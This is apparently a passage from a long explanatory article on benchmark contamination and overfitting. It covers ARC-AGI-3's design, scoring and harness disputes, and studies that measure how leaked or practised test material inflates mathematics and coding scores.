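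Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model must have learned the colour code in training and recognised the format. But the code has been public since 2019, and a model could learn it from ordinary web pages and programs about ARC. The foundation also published its training puzzles for people to train on. The trace is therefore good evidence that Gemini 3 had learned about the benchmark, but only weak evidence that Google had generated look-alike puzzles, and no evidence that the training data included private tasks.

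It also doesn't show how many points the familiarity added. Chollet and colleagues write that the overfitting is happening "accidentally or intentionally", and acknowledge that they can't determine which or quantify its effect. A useful experiment would replace the digits with arbitrary symbols and measure how far scores fall. The drop would show how much a model depends on the familiar format, but not how much it benefits from having practised similar rules.

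Even a very small model can score well on ARC-AGI-1 if it is trained specifically for it. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model. Trained only on ARC data, it solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. The same approach solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the harder rules made specialised preparation less effective, at least for models of that size.

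### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The foundation concluded that private tasks have to differ in kind from anything public. In March 2026 it released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, called environments.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to find out by experimenting, then plan a route to the goal. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers used no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go".

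ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. That is more than four private games for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. The foundation also made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so a developer who trains on variants of the public games should gain little.

To keep the games distinct, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This is a sensible check for similarity within the collection, but it can't stop a developer from inventing thousands of other games, some of which may resemble the private ones.

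The designers also had to make sure players couldn't win by luck. In a preview contest in 2025, the two best entries explored as many actions as they could to find a winning sequence, and the winner scored 12.58%. For the final version, the foundation ran automatic players that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that they never complete a level beyond the tutorial. It also mapped the positions a player could reach in each level and estimated the chance of a random win, which could be no higher than 1 in 10,000. It allowed better odds in tutorials, such as the first level of the game ls20, which a random player wins one time in 355.

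Finally, ten members of the public tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of the ten independently finished every level on their first encounter with it. Designers reworked games that failed this test. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games.

### The scoring formula

An ordinary pass mark would reward an agent that tries everything until something works. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts actions. ARC Prize's current scoring document compares the AI's number of actions on a level, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*:

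level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, its score for the level is (10/100)², or 1%. If it takes 20, it gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, so the time the AI spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score. The baseline is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of players is even.

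A game's score is an average in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. An AI takes 10 actions on the first level and 20 on each of the next two, then gets stuck. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels. An AI that fails only the last level can't score above 66.7%, however few actions it takes on the others. The overall result is the average over all games.

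Published accounts of these rules disagree because the foundation changed them. At launch, the baseline was the second-best human player and the maximum level score was 1.0, as described in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation switched to the median player and a maximum of 1.15 on 14 April, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). It had found that one lucky player could set an unreasonable baseline, for example when the shortest route depended on a blind choice at the start. The change raised scores by about half a percentage point. The formula in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper also squares the 1.15, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and the current scoring document both give 1.15 as the maximum.

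The higher maximum also lets an AI score 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level. If it earns 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

### What "100% solvable by humans" means

The foundation describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten players who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

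An average person would therefore score far below 100%. OpenAI estimated from the same records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, so Alberto's statement that humans reliably score above 90% must be wrong.

*momom2's Shortform*, on LessWrong, called the launch comparison of 100% for humans with under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation had chosen its measures to get a striking result. The complaint is partly right. The 100% means that at least two people finished every game, while the AI figure is an efficiency score that falls steeply with every wasted move. But people still led at launch when both were scored the same way, with roughly 48% against less than 1%, though the people were playing the easier public games.

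### The harness dispute

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had already depended on the harness. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of the tasks at $0.81 per task. The company Poetiq built a harness that has the model refine its answers in a loop, which raised the score to 54% at $31 per task.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation based its official scores on one plain harness for every model. A short prompt tells the model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. The model gets no tools. The foundation wanted to measure how a model handles problems that nobody has prepared it for, and a handmade harness can contain its author's knowledge of the games. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions.

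It also cited a test of a Duke University harness that lets a model write code to search the record of its own moves. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, bp35, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concluded that handmade harnesses don't carry over from games their authors have seen to games they haven't.

That conclusion goes further than the example supports. The foundation reports that researchers developed such harnesses on three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, before testing them on the rest. If so, tr87 was also a new game, and the harness carried over to it very well. bp35 is also much harder for people, since two of 14 finished it, compared with six of 12 for tr87. The results show that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, but two games are too few to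 explain why.

OpenAI challenged the plain harness in July 2026, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. Its models reason privately before they act, and in its own products they can look back at that reasoning later. The official harness deleted the reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but had to work out the game afresh each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

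OpenAI kept the private reasoning and, instead of deleting old moves, used compaction, in which the system summarises a long history. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and produced about one-sixth as much text. The official harness gave 13.3% on the same games, so the changes roughly tripled the score. People often compare the 38.3% with the model's official score of 7.8%, which makes the gain look fivefold, but the official score came from the harder semi-private games. For the same reason, 38.3% doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which had an official score of 30.2%.

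Chollet accepted much of the argument. He replied that harnesses made for the benchmark should stay off limits, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if testers report the settings and the cost. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* notes that it is still unclear whether the official test used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude.

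The foundation now publishes two scores. The standard harness still carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, while the provider adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. In September 2026 the foundation ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard run.

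| Model | Games | Plain or standard harness | Other harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | tr87 variant (public) | 0% | 97.1% (Duke) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | bp35 (public) | 0% | 0% (Duke) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | All 25 public | 13.3% | 38.3% (OpenAI's settings) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55 semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% (provider adapter) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 55 semi-private | 70.3% | 100% (provider adapter) |
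| Gemini 4 Argon | 55 semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% (provider adapter) |

The figures for the last two models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The foundation prohibits public-game scores on its official leaderboard, so these should be semi-private results.

News coverage of GPT-6 Astra often compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that on the same harness the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the provider adapter even with its reasoning switched off. That run had no reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's advantage presumably came from compaction or some other part of the set-up, and OpenAI's account of why the adapter helps may be incomplete.

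Astra's lower score probably reflects unfinished games as well as extra actions. The scoring formula makes the gap look larger, because an AI that finishes every level but takes 26% more actions than the baseline scores about 63%. A modest loss of efficiency could therefore in principle explain all of the lower score. But both harnesses finished the same game at the same reasoning setting in only 167 cases. If the foundation ran all six settings on all 55 games, that is about half of 330, so the standard harness must often have left games unfinished.

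The harness has a smaller effect on coding tests. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. The share of tasks solved differed by at most eight percentage points, but the amount of text per solved task differed by up to fortyfold. The harness probably affects coding scores less because a coding agent's progress is saved in files that it can reread. In a game without instructions, most of the agent's progress is what it has worked out, so a harness that deletes this sets it back to the start.

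Epoch AI also warns that customising the harness for each model encourages developers to adjust it until the score goes up, a worry the foundation shares. But the provider adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human players also remembered their earlier thinking. The standard harness is the same for every model, but it also tests how well each model writes notes to itself. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points on the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapter.

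### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. The foundation studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that the models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 took the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout and played it accordingly.

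The best score on the standard harness then rose very quickly. It reached 7.8% and then 30.2% in July, and 62.7% in September. By December it was 81.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By then, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the provider adapter.

The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, solved 91.25% of ARC-AGI-2's fully private tasks, up from a best score of 24% a year earlier. Three other teams passed the 85% mark required for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and the grand prize for that version remains unclaimed. The winners have published their programs, all of which run offline.

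Before GPT-6 Astra's result, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that any quick improvement on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, later called the result a "meaningful step change" on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. The foundation also said it was not claiming the model was AGI.

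There are good reasons to believe the models have gained a real ability. The semi-private games differ by design from anything a developer could download, and an AI can't win them by guessing. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. It wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used these notes to plan, which is close to what the designers had hoped to test.

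But a developer can prepare without the public games by building thousands of other games that lack instructions and training a model to explore them. The foundation lists this among the kinds of overfitting it wants to discount. Its leaderboard excludes systems made specially for ARC-AGI-3, but nobody can tell from a score what a company included in a general model's training. Each official test also sends the semi-private games to the developer's servers. The foundation considers the risk of a leak small, though the number of such tests has grown with every release.

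Making the private games unlike the public ones also meant that comparing public and private scores could no longer reveal overfitting, as it can on Humanity's Last Exam. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but the public games are easier, so a gap would be expected even without overfitting. Comparing semi-private with fully private scores would be more informative. But to do this with a commercial model, the foundation would have to send the fully private games to an AI company, and they would then no longer be fully private.

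The competition provides the clearest evidence on preparation. Its entries run offline on fully private games, so a leak through a company's servers can't explain Tufa Labs' 72.56%. At the first milestone, in June, ARC Prize described the team's entry as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python programs. A system built for these games can therefore do well on ones that neither it nor its developers have seen, which counts against the idea that preparation should not help. The system also had to generalise, because it had to learn the rules of each new game as it played.

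Results on other tests suggest that the leap was fairly specific. According to TNW, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on a broad index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Astra did better than Sol on long pieces of knowledge work but worse, by a similar amount, on a set of economically important tasks. A general improvement in handling unfamiliar problems might have produced a clearer gain on other tests, although an index of existing tests may contain few tasks that require that ability.

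Both explanations are probably true. The best models can now learn an unfamiliar game of this kind about as efficiently as a typical successful human player, but it is unclear how much practice on similar games contributed to that. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. The first scores on it, before developers have had time to prepare, will be better evidence than further gains on ARC-AGI-3. High scores would support a general ability, but low scores would be harder to interpret because inventing ideas may be more difficult than learning a game.

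## Mathematics tests: measuring how much a leaked test raises scores

Nobody can tell from a score on ARC-AGI-3 how much practice on similar games contributed to it. Researchers have made more progress on this question with mathematics tests, where new questions are fairly easy to write and answers are easy to check. They want to know the difference between a model's score and what it would have scored if its developer had never come across the test. Nobody can observe that second score for a released model, so some researchers give the same model different questions, while others train models that differ only in whether they have seen the test questions and compare their scores.

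Most of this work uses three tests. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, which require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. MATH has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 new problems a year. GSM8K and MATH no longer separate the leading models, but developers still check their training data against them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including items from all three tests, to find identical passages, near-copies and tasks with the same meaning.

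### A fresh copy of GSM8K

In 2024 Scale AI, the data company that later helped build Humanity's Last Exam, paid people to write a test as similar to GSM8K as possible. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes this test, called GSM1k. A model that has learned arithmetic should do equally well on both tests, while one that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

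Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, without help from a language model. Another person solved it without seeing the writer's answer, and the team threw out the problem if their answers differed. The team also dropped some problems with large answers, because models handle large numbers less well and GSM8K has fewer of them. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

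If GSM1k were accidentally harder than GSM8K, every model would look overfitted, so the team checked whether the two tests matched. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people given 15 minutes for each test solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k. Two language models that predate GSM8K's release, and so cannot have trained on it, scored about the same on both tests.

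The check with old models is weak. One of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test, and scores that low can't show whether one test is slightly harder. In the main results, several strong models did no worse on the copy, which is better evidence that the copy isn't harder.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
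| Math-Shepherd (built on Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128k) | 86.9% | 82.5% | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

For a model that solves about three-quarters of the problems, the difference between its scores on two tests of this size has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a small drop may be due to chance. But the scores of 17 of the 63 models fell by more than two standard errors, when chance alone would produce one or two such drops, and only one model's score rose by as much. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and the French company Mistral's family did worse on the copy. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less consistently, while the GPT, Claude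 and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully, or the models may have become good enough at arithmetic to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

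Memorising a quarter of the test adds less than two points to the score of a model that can already solve 93% of it. A strong model can therefore have memorised GSM8K items, as researchers found with one released in 2026, and still show no visible drop on a newly written version of the test.

A drop in score doesn't show its cause either. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K, since models usually assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned it higher probability tended to drop more, but the correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have taught it GSM8K's style of reasoning without the questions. The Llemma models barely dropped, although their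 training data contained a few GSM8K items.

A model could overfit and still be able to reason. Phi-2 scored six points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model 25 times its size.

Researchers later made a replica of the honesty test TruthfulQA too. Such replicas have the same limit as the parallel form that Koretz and colleagues gave to some pupils. GSM1k can detect that a model has learned GSM8K's particular items, but not that it was drilled on thousands of similar problems, because such a model would do well on both tests.

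### Changing the names and numbers

Altering existing questions takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions. The new questions all require the same reasoning as the originals.

Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because changing Sophie to Anna leaves a remembered answer correct, while changing 31 to 46 usually makes it wrong.

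Slightly harder arithmetic would also produce this pattern. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers close to the original range and checked that models could handle the calculations. But all 25 models answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions happened to have easier numbers than the templates usually generate, nearly every model's score would drop, so the 21 drops are not independent pieces of evidence.

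The paper emphasizes the spread in scores across the 50 tests, which was more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could account for this. If a model solves 80% of such questions, its score on a 100-question test has a standard error of four points, and its best and worst scores on 50 independent tests would typically differ by about 18 points. The 50 tests share templates, which should reduce the spread somewhat, but a range of 12 to 15 points is not in itself a sign of fragile reasoning.

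Llama 3 8B's results differ between the two GSM8K studies. Its score fell by five or six points on GSM1k, depending on the version, but only negligibly on GSM-Symbolic. Noise may explain the difference, as GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates. Or the model may have learned the solution steps for particular GSM8K questions. Those steps still work when the numbers change, so only an entirely new question would expose the problem.

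Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant remarks to the questions. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. Phi-3-mini's score fell the most on such questions, by 65 points. These drops show a weakness in the models of 2024, but they can't measure leakage because the added remarks make a question harder even for a model that has never seen the original.

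*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) is an extreme example of the same difficulty. The best models solved all 80 of its programming problems in Python and JavaScript, but no more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages. Those languages are rare in training data and also awkward by design, so both unfamiliarity and awkwardness contribute to the gap.

### Questions newer than the model

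A model can't have trained on a question written after its training ended. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. Competition organisers already check that their problems are original, so the testers get new, difficult questions without paying for them. According to Sharma and Chopra, LiveCodeBench does something similar for programming by continually releasing new problems.

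Balunovic and colleagues compared results on older and newer competitions and found strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024, which developers had often used to advertise their models. Models still did well on newer competitions, which showed that they had substantial mathematical ability. In 2025 several models scored above 84.4%, the mark for the top 1% of human participants in AIME.

The guarantee soon lapses because it covers only models released before the competition. AIME takes place in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 95.0% on the 2025 problems, came out that August. MathArena marks such results with a warning, but a reader who wants only clean comparisons must discard them and wait for the next competition.

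A gap between scores on two years' competitions may also reflect a harder set of problems, and each set is small. MathArena runs every model four times on each problem and treats the answers as independent when it calculates the margin of error. For a model scoring 90% on 30 problems, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points. But a model that solves a problem once will often solve it every time. If all four runs always gave the same result, the standard error would be 5.5 points, and only the worst inflation could be detected from a single competition.

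### Planting copies of MATH in the training data

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch so that they could control the training data, which researchers have to guess at with a released model. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters. Each was trained on ordinary web text plus between zero and 3,162 copies of the entire MATH test set.

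With up to ten copies of the leaked test, scores stayed close to those of clean models. At around 100 copies they jumped almost to the maximum. For a given number of copies, larger models gained more.

The gains came entirely from recall. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed their numbers, contaminated models scored between 0% and 0.04%, no better than clean ones. But models this small can barely do competition mathematics, so they had little ability for the extra practice to improve. The experiment therefore can't show how leaked problems affect a model that already solves many of them.

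Schaeffer and colleagues also measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the correct solution text. This revealed an effect long before the scores did. They fitted a curve of the form

loss = *E* + *C₀* × (training compute)^(−α)

where *E* is the level that loss would approach with unlimited computing power. For clean data *E* was 3.594, and for data with 316 copies it was 0.0347. Roughly speaking, those are average probabilities of 3% and 97% for each successive token, the word fragments that models read and write. Nearly every model that had seen even one copy got below the clean limit, so in this sense a single copy was worth more than any amount of computing power. That conclusion shouldn't be taken literally, because it extrapolates to infinity from five small sizes of model and one kind of web data.

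Training for longer on fresh text, up to 16 times the usual amount, diluted the copies of the test and weakened their effect. Further training on MATH's separate practice problems lowered the loss on the test for models that had seen fewer than ten copies, but raised it for those that had seen more. The models in the second group were forgetting memorised solutions faster than they were learning to solve new problems. They had not simply become worse at mathematics, since the same training usually lowered their loss on altered problems. A fall in test score after such training might therefore mean that the effect of contamination is fading.

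Memorised solutions are also easy to disrupt by raising the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from zero to one cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by up to a factor of 40, but only halved the already tiny scores of lightly contaminated models.

Long solutions are harder to recite because the model must make more correct choices in a row. If a model has a 99% chance of getting each token right, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found that loss usually falls along the solution as *E* + *A* × *t*^(−α), where *t* is the position of the token and the constants are different from those in the compute formula. If *E* is above zero, some risk of error remains at every token, and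 the chance of completing the solution shrinks exponentially with its length. If *E* is about zero and α is greater than one, the risk falls so fast that the model can recite a solution of almost any length, though extra randomness can take away this ability.

They call a high temperature a "truth serum" that separates memorisation from ability, but their models had too little mathematical ability to test this properly. It would be useful to try it on a model that can solve half of MATH without having memorised those problems and has memorised part of the rest.

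A hundred copies of MATH also made up a much larger share of the training data than they would in a commercial run. The largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and MATH has about 1.4 million, so 100 copies were around 2% of the total. In a training run of 30 trillion tokens, roughly the scale Meta has reported for Llama 4, the same share would require more than 400,000 copies. But larger models memorise from fewer repetitions, so the threshold for a leading model could be higher or lower than 100 copies.

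The project unexpectedly found a grading error unrelated to leakage. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, had a fault in one of its methods for grading MATH and scored the test's own reference solutions at only about 70%. This error of about 30 percentage points was larger than any drop on GSM1k. The developers fixed it in August 2025.

### The same question with and without a leak

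*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports a more tightly controlled experiment on larger models, with programming tasks instead of mathematics. Each of the 2,048 tasks contains a meaningless key and four possible values to insert into a short program. A private list gives the correct value for each key, and nobody could work out these pairings from the task. A model that has not seen the list can only guess, so it scores about 25%.

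Singh split the tasks in half and trained two adapters (small sets of added weights) for each model and programming language, one on the answers to each half. Every task therefore had one result from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that was not, so the leaked and clean questions did not differ in difficulty.

Exposure raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, and two programming languages. The effect persisted after rewording, and was still 2.8 to 5.6 points when Singh changed the names of the tables or functions in the program. Rewording eliminated the gains in the MATH experiment, possibly because Schaeffer's models had to recite a whole solution from a familiar opening, while Singh's reworded tasks kept the same link between key and answer.

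Although each answer appeared 64 times in training, a gain of 10.7 points over guessing means that the model recalled only about 14% of the answers. This was partly due to Singh's settings, because the adapters ran at a reduced strength that differed between models. The results show convincingly that a leak raises scores, but they don't justify subtracting 3 or 10 points from scores on a real benchmark. They also provide little evidence about questions that a model could have solved anyway.

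### Near-copies that filters miss

Developers usually look for leaked items by searching for shared strings of text, which misses reworded near-copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for "semantic duplicates", training items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it.

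They used Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, and searched all of its later-stage data and a 1% sample of the web-scale data from the first stage.

1. Convert every training item and test item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each test item, find the training items with the most similar numbers.
3. Ask Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether each pair is a real duplicate, and have the stronger Gemini 3 Pro recheck the pairs it flags.

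The search found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. Standard filters, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, each caught no more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. The search also found exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which had reported results on that test, has since fixed the error.

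The Codeforces figure is less reliable than the one for MBPP. A problem counts as contaminated if any of 100 candidate pairs is a duplicate, so even if the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of pairs, 63% of problems would appear contaminated by mistake. Compared with the researchers' own labels, the first judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5%, though the recheck should have removed many of these errors. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many to be explained by false alarms.

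To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues gave Olmo 3 extra training on copies of half of each test, with solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on both halves and on a related test.

| Test | Extra training on | Score on copied half | Score on other half | Score on related test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
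| MuSR | Near-copies (most varied kind) | 87.5% | 87.9% | 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Near-copies (reworded) | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Near-copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

The paper's title best fits its results on MuSR, a test that asks questions about invented stories such as murder mysteries. Training on near-copies of half the test raised scores by about 20 points on both halves, but did not raise scores on a related test of detective stories. The researchers call this shallow generalization. Training on material that was only similar in topic had no such effect.

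ZebraLogic and MBPP fit less well. Training on near-copies of ZebraLogic hardly helped. Training on near-copies of MBPP raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by almost 12 points, which means the model learned something about programming. Even the MuSR result has a weakness. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective stories before and after training, so that test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

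Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a rate of duplication they consider realistic. They estimated from MBPP that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item, and mixed near-copies of MuSR items into ordinary training data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than the same models trained on clean data, even on MuSR items with no copies in the training data. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

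Four near-copies per item is a realistic amount for MBPP, which contains standard exercises such as flattening a nested list, but not for MuSR, where the search of Olmo's data found no duplicates. Because every item in half of the test had four near-copies, the copies also made up 5% of the training mixture. The experiment shows that a plausible amount of near-copying can raise scores by ten points, but not that this has happened to MuSR scores. None of the tests in this study covers mathematics.

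### Practice without any leak

A developer can raise a model's GSM8K score without using copies or near-copies of the test questions, by training it on many other word problems. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term covers deliberate benchmaxxing, general practice at answering questions, and choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and propose correcting for it instead of banning it.

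They compared 56 base models, which are language models that have completed the first large stage of training but have not yet learned to follow instructions. Around November 2023, developers began to describe adding question-and-answer material at this stage. The researchers therefore split the models at that date and fitted the equation

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *A* is the score, *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same computing power. The difference was 19 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

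The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K and about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, a difference that was not statistically significant. Older models improved a great deal and newer ones much less, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar questions.

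Two more experiments support this explanation. In one, the researchers trained only the older models on the practice material, and the trained versions scored 22 points higher on GSM8K than the untrained ones, close to the gap between new and old models. In the other, they gave the new and old models the same further training, and the gap between them disappeared.

They also changed the format of the questions. In MMLU's usual format, a model is shown four lettered options and picks one. In the second format, the tester takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. On two other tests, newer models had an advantage of 11 to 12 points in the lettered format but almost none in the second. The pattern was the same on MMLU. Memorised facts should have helped in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice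 questions.

The correction also changed comparisons between companies. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked far better than Meta's Llama 2, and both looked far better than Pythia, a research family that scored no better than guessing. After all three had the same practice, their scores rose with computing power at about the same rate, and none was clearly ahead.

A fresh copy of GSM8K would not have revealed most of the gain from practice. Practice seems to have raised newer models' scores by 19 points, while the largest drop on GSM1k, which is such a copy, was eight points. The two figures come from different sets of models, but they suggest that legitimate preparation can distort a comparison more than leaked questions do.

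Whether the advantage from practice distorts a comparison depends on the comparison's purpose. Corrected scores are a better guide for a company that wants to adapt a base model to its own work, because what matters to it is performance after training. Someone who will use the model as it is needs the uncorrected scores, since a model that has practised word problems is better at them. The correction does not separate useful practice from narrow preparation, because it removes the advantage of both. It also requires training each model further, which outsiders can rarely do on equal terms for the leading commercial models.

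## Test questions recovered from released models

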